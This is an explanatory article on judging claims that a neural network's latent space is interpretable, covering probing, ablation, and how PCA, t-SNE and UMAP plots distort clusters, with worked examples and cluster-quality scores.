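# What counts as evidence that a learned latent space is interpretable

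## What it means to call a latent space interpretable

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of calculations that produce intermediate lists of numbers. Researchers often study these lists, as well as the outputs, to find out what the network has learned. All the lists a network can produce at a given stage form its latent space, in which each input occupies one point. Many papers call such a space interpretable, often because a two-dimensional plot of the points shows recognisable groups. But "interpretable" can mean several things, and a plot is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

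### A small image classifier

For example, a network that classifies images of handwritten digits might have three layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The usual training set, MNIST, holds 60,000 such images, each a grid of 784 grey values. The first layer turns an image's 784 values into 128 numbers, the second turns those into 64, and the last produces ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants, and the first two then replace negative results with zero. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

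The list that a layer computes for one image is that layer's activation for the image. Writing x for the image, the second layer's activation is a = f₂(f₁(x)), a list of 64 numbers. The ten scores are then z = Wa + c, where W is a table with 10 rows and 64 columns and c holds ten constants. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 64 numbers fix a point in a space of 64 dimensions. That space is the latent space of the second layer, and the examples below all concern it. (Papers also speak of "embeddings" or "representations".)

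The weights start out random, and so do the answers. Training adjusts the weights to minimise or maximise a quantity called the training objective. For a classifier, this is usually cross-entropy, a measure of error. To compute it, one converts the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and averages −log p over the training images, where p is the probability assigned to the correct digit. The error is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The objective depends on the 64 numbers only through the ten scores. It does not specify how the activations should be arranged in their space, which is why researchers examine that arrangement.

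### The argument from a picture

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run a few thousand test images through the network and record the activation for each.
2. Apply a projection, a map from the latent space to two dimensions, so that each activation gets a place on the page. Common choices are PCA, which keeps the directions along which the points vary most, and t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep near neighbours together.
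3. Colour each point by a label tied to the task, here the correct digit.
4. Observe ten patches of colour with little mixing, and conclude that the network has organised its latent space by digit and that the space is therefore interpretable.

Researchers used dimensionality reduction to study neural networks before modern deep learning. In 1991, Elman used PCA to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed the words of a sentence, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists 45 articles that plot a neural network's latent space with t-SNE or UMAP, on subjects including deepfake detection, music, medical images and aerial photography. Draganov and Dohn collected these articles as examples,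 so the list shows that such plots are widespread but can't be used to estimate what share of papers include them.

According to Draganov and Dohn, these articles use the plot to verify that the network extracts the right features. The intuition is reasonable, since a network that has learned to tell two kinds of input apart should place them in different parts of its latent space, and a plot should show the separation.

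Draganov and Dohn offer a counter-example, also with handwritten digits. They trained VGG11, a standard image network, deliberately slowly on MNIST and plotted the activations of one late layer at four stages of training. The network classified more than 90% of images correctly at three of these stages, but only 72% at the other. Colleagues who looked at the plots failed to identify the less accurate stage about half the time. Random guessing would fail three-quarters of the time, so the plots did carry some information, though an informal poll of coworkers can't measure the rate precisely.

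The last step of the argument makes two unsupported inferences. The first is that groups in the plot are also groups in the 64-dimensional latent space. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) documents that projections of the same data can change from run to run, or stay stable while fitting noise, so the plotted groups need not exist in the latent space. The second is that groups in the latent space make it interpretable, which even a perfect projection would not justify.

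### An ambiguous word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers often called their models interpretable without defining the term, which covered several distinct ideas. Lipton mainly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which covers whatever else one can extract from a trained model. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through its entire calculation in a reasonable time. Even the small digit classifier, with roughly 109,000 weights, is too large for that. Plots of a latent space are post-hoc interpretations. Lipton accepts that such interpretations can be useful without explaining the model's mechanism, but asks that papers offering them set a clear objective and give evidence that the interpretation meets it.

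Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. By this definition, interpretability depends on the audience, so a researcher's satisfaction with their own plot is weak evidence that anyone else will understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim found that much evaluation in the field rested on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They did not dismiss this standard. People are the right judges of what people can understand, and a notion of interpretability that seems reasonable to them has passed a first test. But the standard can't be used to compare two models that both look reasonable.

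### Four claims

Calling a latent space "interpretable" usually means making one of four claims, each of which can be wrong for different reasons: it separates groups, a property can be decoded from it, the model uses its structure, or people find it understandable.

Groups are *separated* when they lie apart in the full latent space. Suppose the claim is that 4s and 9s form separate groups in the digit classifier. If the 64-number activation for a typical 4 is as close to those for 9s as it is to those for other 4s, the claim is false, even if a plot shows a wide gap between the groups.

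A property is *decodable* when a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the activations. To test whether the slant of the handwriting is decodable, one would train a probe on the activations from some images and test it on the activations from others. If the probe did no better than guessing, slant would not be decodable, at least by probes of that kind.

When a latent space separates images of handwritten digits into groups by digit, a classifier can almost always decode the digit by finding the nearest group. Other properties of the images may still be lost. Suppose training has mapped all the 4s to nearly the same point, all the 9s to another, and so on for each digit. The ten groups are then very well separated, but the space no longer encodes slant, which varies among images of the same digit. A researcher who looked at these groups would be right to say that the network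 separates the digits, but wrong to conclude that it has captured the structure of handwriting.

The reverse can also happen. For example, crossed and uncrossed 7s might differ by 6 units on average in one of the 64 coordinates and not at all in the others, while every coordinate varies independently within each group, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The typical distance would then be about √128, or 11.3, between two 7s of the same kind and about √164, or 12.8, between two of different kinds, so distance would barely separate the groups. Yet a probe that uses only the one informative coordinate would classify 99.9% of the 7s correctly.

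Structure in a latent space counts as *used* if altering it changes the model's output as predicted. Researchers can test this by intervening, for example by ablation (removing or overwriting part of an activation). If the output stays the same or changes in some other way, the claim that the structure is used fails.

The classifier's last layer shows how a property can be decodable without being used. Because W has only ten rows, the scores depend on at most ten independent directions in the latent space. That leaves at least 54 independent directions v for which Wv = 0. Moving an activation a any distance along one of them does not change any of the ten scores, because W(a + tv) = Wa for every t. If thicker pen strokes shift activations along such a direction, a probe can predict stroke thickness perfectly even though the shift has no effect on the network's answers.

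The same result can arise more naturally in large language models. Each layer adds its output to a running total. *Representational Evidence*, part of an online framework for judging claims about network mechanisms, points out that a variable can therefore remain decodable long after the last computation that used it.

Finally, structure is *understandable* when it lets people predict or control what the model does. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a suitable test, forward simulation, in which people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The claim fails if people who have seen the plot do no better than people who have not. The informative test images are untidy digits that the network may get wrong, because anyone can predict an accurate digit classifier's answer for a tidy 4 by reading the 4.

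A network can use structure that people can't understand. Let w₄ and w₉ be the rows of W that produce the scores for 4 and 9, and let u = w₄ − w₉. Apart from a constant, the gap between the two scores is u·a. Suppose we subtract from every activation its component along u, so that u·a becomes zero for every image. We can predict that the network will lose its ability to tell 4s from 9s, because the gap between the two scores is now the same for all images. So the network does use this direction. But u consists of 64 numbers, each weighting a coordinate that can depend on all 784 pixels. Someone who studies u may be able to break the distinction, which is a crude kind of control, and still have no idea which untidy 4 the network will take for a 9.

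People can also feel that they understand a structure that plays no part in the computation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a striking graphic can give people a strong sense of understanding even if it misrepresents its subject. Barez and colleagues argue that researchers across the field often show that their explanations are informative to people but pay less attention to whether they match the model's mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. A test of understanding therefore has to measure what people can predict, not just whether they find the plot clear.

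### How researchers now sort the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use three levels of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From lowest to highest, associational evidence shows whether A goes together with B, interventional evidence shows whether changing A changes B, and counterfactual evidence shows whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Their running example is a language model that refuses certain requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, one can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

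On Pearl's causal ladder, claims that groups are separated or that a property is decodable are associational, and claims that the model uses the structure are interventional. The ladder doesn't cover whether people understand the structure. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat human interpretability as a separate dimension when evaluating methods, alongside causal validity and three others.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how well researchers keep to these limits, comparing the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may intend loosely, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings. Still, the result suggests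 that readers cannot safely infer from a claim's verb what kind of evidence supports it.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

The one advantage of plots over the tests described above is that the researcher doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. A probe requires a property and examples labelled with it, and an ablation requires some structure to remove. Despite their criticism, Draganov and Dohn call plotting the natural first step when no labels exist, and credit t-SNE and UMAP with a remarkable ability to pick up meaningful patterns.

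Suppose that in a plot of the digit classifier's latent space the 7s fall into two patches. The researcher opens some images from each and notices that the 7s in one patch have a bar through the stem. Nobody had labelled the images for this, and perhaps nobody would have thought to without the plot. The researcher can then check whether crossed and uncrossed 7s are separated in the full 64-dimensional space, whether a probe can tell them apart in new images, and whether removing the difference changes any of the network's answers. Any of these checks could come out negative.

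Leavitt and Morcos assign this role to intuition in general. They consider it essential for working out which questions matter, provided that researchers then state falsifiable hypotheses. *On UMAP's true loss function (2021)*, a mathematical analysis of the method, likewise advises testing insights from UMAP data exploration experimentally.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) examined biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that researchers frequently use projections for both exploring and confirming, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. In the case of the 7s, the idea cannot be tested on the same plot that suggested it. A fair test would use new images that someone has sorted into crossed and uncrossed before looking at their activations.

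## How two-dimensional pictures of a latent space are made and how they mislead

In 64 dimensions, 65 points can all be the same distance apart, but on a page only three can. Every projection of a latent space onto a page therefore distorts some distances, and the common methods differ in which relationships they preserve. A researcher who sees the 7s fall into two patches needs to know how the method produced them and whether quite different data could have produced the same patches.

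### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation from each activation, then finds the direction along which the results vary most. The second direction is the one with the most remaining variance among those at right angles to the first. The plot places each image according to how far its activation extends along these two directions. As Draganov and Dohn note, this simple objective allows precise claims about the data, because each axis accounts for a known share of the total variance.

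PCA can shrink distances but never stretch them, so two groups 6 units apart in the plot are at least 6 units apart in the latent space. However, the plot doesn't show the spread in the other 62 dimensions. In the earlier example, crossed and uncrossed 7s differ by 6 units in a single coordinate. With equal numbers of both kinds, that coordinate has a variance of 10 (1 within each kind, plus 3² from the gap between them), while each of the others has a variance of 1. It therefore becomes the first principal component, and the plot shows two clean groups, even though in the full space two 7s of different kinds are typically only slightly farther apart than two of the same kind.

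PCA can also hide a real difference. If two other coordinates each had a standard deviation of 4 (a variance of 16), PCA would plot those two, and the crossed and uncrossed 7s would overlap completely.

### t-SNE

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) starts from the distances between activations and turns them into affinities, which express how strongly each image counts another as a neighbour. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the activations of images i and j, the affinity of i for j is

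p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all images except i. The affinities of one image add up to 1 and fall quickly with distance. The width σᵢ differs from image to image. The user sets a number called the perplexity, often 30, and the software picks each σᵢ so that the entropy of the image's affinities is log₂ of that number. Perplexity acts roughly as the number of neighbours that count. The method then combines the two directions into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of images.

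Points on the page have affinities too. If eᵢⱼ is the distance between two of them, then

qᵢⱼ = (1 + eᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + eₖₗ²)⁻¹,

with the sum taken over all pairs, counting each in both orders. The quantity that t-SNE minimises is the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Drawing two close neighbours far apart increases L much more than drawing two distant points close together. The algorithm usually starts the points at random positions near the origin and moves them step by step to reduce L. In the early steps it multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, which encourages tight clumps. L has many local minima, so different starting positions can produce different pictures.

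### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) keeps only each image's k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The similarity of image i to a neighbour j is exp(−(dᵢⱼ − dᵢ₁)/σᵢ), where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, dᵢ₁ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is set so that the k similarities add up to log₂ k. Similarities to all other images are zero. The similarity u of i to j and the similarity v of j to i are combined into a single value for the pair, μ = u + v − uv. Each pair of points on the page also has a similarity ν, which falls with distance. The published loss is a cross-entropy, the sum over pairs of −μ log ν − (1 − μ) log(1 − ν). The first term pulls similar points together and the second pushes dissimilar points apart.

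In practice, UMAP minimises a different loss. To save time, the software samples pairs in proportion to μ, pulls each pair together, and pushes one of the two away from m randomly chosen points. *On UMAP's true loss function* shows that this leaves the attraction as intended but reduces the weight on the repulsion from 1 − μ to roughly m log₂(k)/n. With k = 15 neighbours, m = 5 random points per pull and n = 10,000 images, the weight is about 0.002 instead of nearly 1.

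The weaker repulsion makes shapes too thin. Given 1,000 points that already formed a two-dimensional ring, and started from the correct layout, UMAP squeezed the ring almost to a line. The exact similarities also matter little. Inverting all the positive similarities left a plot of roundworm cells looking much the same, so the picture mostly reflects which points are neighbours and not how near they are.

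In examples from Draganov and Dohn, UMAP produced similar pictures of a flat sheet, a sheet with a line of points sticking out of it, and a sheet with heavy noise in the third dimension. But its picture of a rolled-up sheet changed considerably when they added 10 or 20 points that lay exactly on the sheet. PCA's pictures showed the differences between the first three sheets, and its picture of the rolled-up sheet stayed the same when the points were added.

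### One plot for strongly and barely clustered data

A common measure of how well groups are separated is the silhouette score. For a given point, let A be the average distance to the other members of its own group, and B the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

s = (B − A) / max(A, B),

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. It approaches 1 when the groups are tiny compared with the gaps between them. At 0 there is no separation, and a negative score means that points tend to lie closer to another group than to their own.

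Suppose four points form two pairs. The squared distance is 1 within a pair and 9 between points from different pairs, so the distances are 1 and 3 and every point has a silhouette score of (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. The pairs can be pictured as the ends of two rods of length 1, at right angles to each other and to the line joining their centres, which are 2.9 apart. Adding 99 to every squared distance gives 100 and 108. The rods are now 10 long, but their centres are only 7.6 apart. The distances are 10 and 10.39, so the silhouette score falls to 0.39/10.39 = 0.04.

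t-SNE treats these two datasets as identical. In the first, a point's affinity for its partner is

exp(−1/2σ²) / [exp(−1/2σ²) + 2 exp(−9/2σ²)].

In the second dataset, the squared distances of 1 and 9 become 100 and 108. This multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by exp(−99/2σ²), so the factor cancels. With σ² = 2, for example, the affinity in both datasets is 0.787 for the partner and 0.1065 for each of the other two points. The entropies also match, so a given perplexity leads to the same σ, and the rest of the calculation is the same for both datasets.

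The loss for these affinities is zero when both members of each pair are on the same spot and the two spots are 2.53 units apart, because every q then equals its p. This layout has a silhouette score of 1, although the original data may score 0.67 or 0.04. PCA would distinguish the two datasets, because it draws the long rods as long.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that this holds in general. For any grouped dataset and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, they construct a second dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original. t-SNE has exactly the same possible final layouts for both datasets at every perplexity. The proof shrinks the original distances while adding a growing constant to their squares. Shrinking doesn't change the affinities because each σᵢ shrinks in proportion. As the constant grows relative to the shrunken distances,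 all distances approach the same value and the silhouette score moves continuously towards zero. Equivalent theorems hold for two other clustering measures.

Bergam and colleagues showed the effect on real data with PBMC3k, a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They built an "impostor" dataset whose distances are all nearly equal, and its t-SNE plot is very hard to tell from the plot of the real cells. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours. The groups in the plot therefore reflect something about the data, but readers cannot judge from the width of the gaps how well separated the groups are.

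An exact impostor of n points needs n − 1 dimensions, so this construction cannot produce one for 5,000 activations in a 64-dimensional latent space. But ordinary noise can have nearly the same effect, because independent variation in many coordinates adds a similar amount to every squared distance. The differences between these amounts shrink relative to the total as the number of coordinates grows. When Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two groups in spaces of 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension increased, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed. They acknowledge that this can be an advantage, since a method that ignores a constant added to every squared distance can recover groups obscured by noise.

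The nearly equal distances also make the plot fragile. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1% or less, and got strikingly different plots depending on the change. They proved that every final layout t-SNE can produce can come from data that is arbitrarily close to equidistant.

### Single points and outliers

A single extra point can also hide the clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE drew them as two clusters. When they added one point at the average position of the others, the clusters disappeared.

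Adding a point at the centre of the data can distort a t-SNE plot because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. If each of 2,000 coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, two typical points lie about √4,000, or 63, apart, but each is only about √2,000, or 45, from the centre. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and takes up much of their affinity, especially at low perplexity. The PCA plot of the same data barely changed. UMAP was less affected by a single point, although several such points changed the shape of its clusters.

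The attack also weakens the clusters in plots of a real network's latent space. Bergam and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to compute activations for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points, placed to connect articles across topics, could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. The points were added deliberately, and nothing suggests that such points are common in ordinary data. Still, a few inputs with activations unusually close to the average could have a similar effect by accident.

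t-SNE has the opposite effect on points far from all the others, pulling them in. Every point's affinities add up to 1, however distant its neighbours are, so even an extreme outlier has a substantial attraction to other points. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the rest by the diameter of the rest or by 1, whichever is larger. They proved that in a t-SNE plot of many points this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, whatever the data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

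A t-SNE plot is a poor tool for finding inputs that a network represents unusually, though these may be the most interesting ones to someone inspecting a latent space.

### Shapes that PCA produces from noise

PCA does well in these comparisons, but it has artefacts of its own, especially when the points come in an order. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the result of applying PCA to a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. Component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The walk's position along component k at step t of n is proportional to cos(πkt/n), which is a smooth curve even though the steps are random.

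These formulas predict that the points lie on a parabola, often called a horseshoe. If θ = πt/n, the horizontal coordinate is proportional to cos θ and the vertical one to cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1. A simulated random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. The plot suggests a process that moves from one end to the other with a single turn, and its two axes account for three quarters of the variance. An online essay, *The purposeful drunkard*, shows the same effect with a random walk in 500 dimensions that seems to cross the page toward a clear destination.

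Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of a network's weights during training. For ResNet-50, a large image classifier, they found the variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. Similar arcs could appear in plots of sequential activations, such as one for each word of a long text.

Randomness is not required. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a finding by the neuroscientist Shinn that PCA extracts oscillations from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same form but are shifted in time. The case of shifted signals has a short derivation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose every neuron produces the same bump of activity z(t), but neuron i does so with its own strength aᵢ and a small shift in time τᵢ. Its response is then

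aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t).

Without the shifts, the only component would be the bump itself. The shifts add a second, shaped like the bump's rate of change z′, which is positive as the bump rises and negative as it falls. Plotting one component against the other gives a closed loop, although nothing in the data goes round in a circle.

An arc or a loop in a PCA plot may still reflect real structure in the latent space. If a network ordered handwritten digits by their slant, PCA might well produce an arc. But many kinds of smooth or wandering data would produce the same arc, so the shape alone is weak evidence for any particular explanation. It helps to compare the plot with PCA plots of random walks that have the same number of steps and dimensions.

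### What t-SNE guarantees

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that t-SNE draws separate clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated clusters. Someone reading a plot needs the converse, that clusters shown in the plot are strong clusters in the data. These proofs do not establish the converse, and the theorem of Bergam and colleagues implies that they could not.

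The conditions are also demanding. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) explain in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* that Linderman and Steinerberger require every two points in the same cluster to have an affinity above a certain minimum. In a standard set of handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues found that 48% of such pairs fell below it. The proof by Arora and colleagues requires roughly round clusters, separated by distances that grow with the number of points, and none of the datasets Yang and colleagues checked met that separation condition. These findings limit where the proofs apply, but they don't show that t-SNE fails on such data, because the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary. t-SNE plots of handwritten digits usually show clear clusters.

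Yang and colleagues found five datasets on which t-SNE fails. In each, sorting the points by group reveals clear blocks of mutual neighbours, but the t-SNE plot shows no major clusters. One dataset, of a million cells, appeared as nearly a single ball. On the three smallest datasets, they tried other perplexities and better optimisers, but neither helped. A different method showed the groups clearly, but its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss than t-SNE's own. In these cases, the failure therefore comes from the loss itself rather than from poor optimisation. A researcher who sees no groups in a plot can't conclude that the latent space has none.

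### The dispute over single-cell plots

The most detailed argument about whether such plots are worth making comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers describe each cell by the activity of thousands of genes and rely heavily on t-SNE and UMAP. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that the distortions make the plots counterproductive even for exploring data.

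They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest neighbours in the two-dimensional picture. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. At 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 cells. The picture also poorly preserved the order in which cell types neighbour each other, with correlations of 0.4 or less. These results undermine the habit of treating the distance between two clusters in the picture as a measure of their similarity, which *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* lists as a common mistake.

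In another test, Chari and Pachter merged two datasets of pancreas cells by two different methods. In the full space, both methods mixed the datasets to a similar degree, but in the UMAP plots one result looked well mixed and the other did not. Anyone who compares two networks by their plots could be misled in the same way.

"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" describes a method that forces any dataset into a chosen outline, such as an elephant's. The elephant-shaped plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better.

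Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They added measures of neighbours and groups, and by these measures the t-SNE and UMAP plots are clearly not arbitrary. A cell's neighbours on the page matched its type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. The plots also retained more than 15% of each cell's ten true nearest neighbours, compared with less than 5%, and their silhouette scores were more than 0.3 higher.

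A t-SNE plot reliably shows what type of cell surrounds a given cell, but not which cells those are, since no method retained as many as 40% of the true neighbours. t-SNE and UMAP plots also had much higher silhouette scores than the gene data. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances in the gene data are a poor guide and that preserving them may be undesirable. The four-point example allows a less favourable reading, in which the plot makes modest groups look distinct. Both readings can be true of the same plot, since the groups may be real and the gaps between them exaggerated.

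The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore also used a simulated dataset whose true classes they knew, and reached the same conclusions. Digit labels don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the network's activations.

Lause and colleagues end up disagreeing with Chari and Pachter less than the papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the plots distort distances, and neither recommends them for quantitative analysis. They differ over whether the plots are a good source of hypotheses. Lause and colleagues believe they are, provided that researchers then test the hypotheses in the original high-dimensional data. Their measurements support using a plot to notice possible groups, while Chari and Pachter's are a good reason not to draw conclusions from how the groups are arranged.

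### Checks on a projection

The simplest way to check a plot is to find each image's ten nearest neighbours in the latent space and its ten nearest in the plot, then measure what share appear in both lists. With 5,000 images, a random layout would score about 0.2%. A plot that scores 15% is far better than chance, but on average eight or nine of the ten images nearest a point in the plot are not among its ten nearest in the latent space. Of two related measures, trustworthiness penalises false neighbours that the plot has created, and continuity penalises true neighbours that it has separated. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that shows where a plot distorts distances most.

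It also helps to repeat the projection with different random starting positions, or seeds, and compare the layouts. The Procrustes distance between two layouts is how far apart matching points remain, relative to the size of the layout, after centring both and rotating or reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found variation of roughly 17–27% between random starts for a version of t-SNE designed for networks of linked items.

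Wang and colleagues point out that changing the perplexity alters the affinities before the optimisation begins, so two plots made at different perplexities are fitted to different affinities. If a cluster splits when the perplexity changes, the optimiser may have rearranged the same neighbourhoods, or the neighbourhoods may have changed. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the starting positions fixed while varying a setting, so that random variation doesn't obscure its effect.

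*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* ran UMAP at its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets and found that stability varied greatly between datasets. For points arranged in three-dimensional circles, the number of visible clusters changed between runs. The paper proposes aligning all the runs and plotting each point's median position, coloured by how much the point moves. On average, these median plots did about as well as single runs on standard quality measures.

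A plot that looks the same in every run can still mislead. The same researchers applied UMAP to points drawn from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters. The plots showed denser and sparser regions that were almost identical in every run, because UMAP was fitting the same accidental irregularities each time. The researchers propose adding a little noise to the data before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false structure with little average effect on quality, while larger amounts damaged the local neighbourhoods. They have not yet tested whether people draw better conclusions from plots made this way.

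None of these checks would detect the impostor dataset of Bergam and colleagues. It has the same nearest neighbours as the original, so it scores the same on neighbour preservation, and t-SNE has the same possible layouts for both datasets, whatever the seed or perplexity. The silhouette score differs between the two datasets, but only when it is calculated from the full activations rather than the plot.

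## Measuring clusters and separate factors in the full space

In the full latent space, researchers can use a score instead of judging by eye. Some scores, such as the silhouette score, use only the distances between activations. Others compare groups of activations with labels, or check whether single coordinates follow single properties of the input. Each score depends on an assumption about what a group looks like, and two scores can give completely different results for the same points.

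### Six points on a line

Suppose that six activations lie on a line, with class A at 0, 1, 10 and 11 and class B at 5 and 6. Every point has the same label as its nearest neighbour. But the point at 0 is on average 7.33 from the rest of its class and only 5.5 from class B, which gives it a silhouette score of (5.5 − 7.33)/7.33 = −0.25. The point at 11 also scores −0.25, the points at 1 and 10 score −0.325, and the two in class B score 0.8. The average score is 0.075, which indicates almost no separation.

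A class is a set of inputs with the same label, and a cluster is a set of points that lie close together, so a class need not be one cluster. The score is low because class A consists of two clusters with class B between them. Treating the points as three pairs raises the average to 0.79.

Two other common scores also use only distances. For the Davies–Bouldin index, let σᵢ be the average distance from the members of cluster i to its centre, and Dᵢⱼ the distance between the centres of clusters i and j. Each cluster gets the largest value of (σᵢ + σⱼ)/Dᵢⱼ over all other clusters j, and the index is the average of these values. Lower is better. The Calinski–Harabasz index, for which higher is better, is

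CH = [between / (k − 1)] / [within / (n − k)],

where n is the number of points and k the number of clusters. "Within" is the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. "Between" is the sum of squared distances from each cluster's centre to the centre of all the data, with each cluster weighted by its size.

In the example, both classes are centred at 5.5, so the Davies–Bouldin index divides by zero and the Calinski–Harabasz index is zero, the worst possible result on each. Both indices reduce a cluster to its centre and spread, so they suit compact, roughly round clusters. They would also fail on a ring of points around a tight ball, however wide the gap between the ring and the ball.

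Nearest-neighbour purity is the average share of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point, and it makes no assumption about overall shape. The purity of the six points is 1 with one neighbour per point but drops to 0.5 with two, because every point's second neighbour belongs to the other class. Random labels would average 0.47. The number of neighbours therefore has to be smaller than the smallest cluster.

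van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, use a version of this score to find out why expected groups are missing from a plot. They examine the network of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before drawing anything. A point's precision is the share of its links, weighted by strength, that lead to points with the same label. Its recall is the share of all points with that label to which it has a link. If precision is low, the drawing step has little chance of producing clean groups. If precision and recall are high but the plot shows no groups, the drawing step has lost them.

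### Agreement with labels

Another approach is to run a clustering algorithm without using the labels, then measure how well the clusters match them. A popular algorithm, k-means, assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

The Rand index is the share of all pairs of points on which clusters and labels agree, either by putting both points together or by keeping them apart. Most pairs of images show different digits, so this is easy to satisfy. If ten digits are equally common, ten random clusters of equal size agree with the labels on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

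ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E),

where RI is the Rand index and E its expected value for random groupings with the same sizes. Random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how many bits of information a point's cluster gives about its label. In one common form,

NMI = I(U; V) / √(H(U) H(V)),

where I is the mutual information between clusters U and labels V, and H is entropy. The table compares two ways of grouping the six points.

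| Score | Grouped by class | Grouped as three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.075 | 0.79 |
| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | infinite | 0.2 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 0 | 100 |
| ARI against the labels | 1 | 0.44 |
| NMI against the labels | 1 | 0.76 |

The three pairs have better distance scores than the classes but worse label scores. A point's pair determines its label, so the label scores are worse only because the pairs divide class A. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) states the assumption behind this penalty, which is that the classes capture all meaningful structure and any further division is unnecessary complexity. This assumption is often wrong for someone exploring a latent space, who may be looking for divisions within a class, such as crossed and uncrossed 7s.

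Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, produced the same conflict with about 3,000 simulated points in three clumps, two of which shared a label. Reducing the number of k-means clusters from three to two lowered the silhouette score from 0.746 to 0.608 but raised the ARI from 0.499 to a perfect 1. They also found the conflict in wrist-sensor recordings of people climbing and descending stairs. Grouped by activity, the recordings had a silhouette score of −0.035. The two clusters that k-means found scored 0.702 but matched the activities slightly worse than chance.

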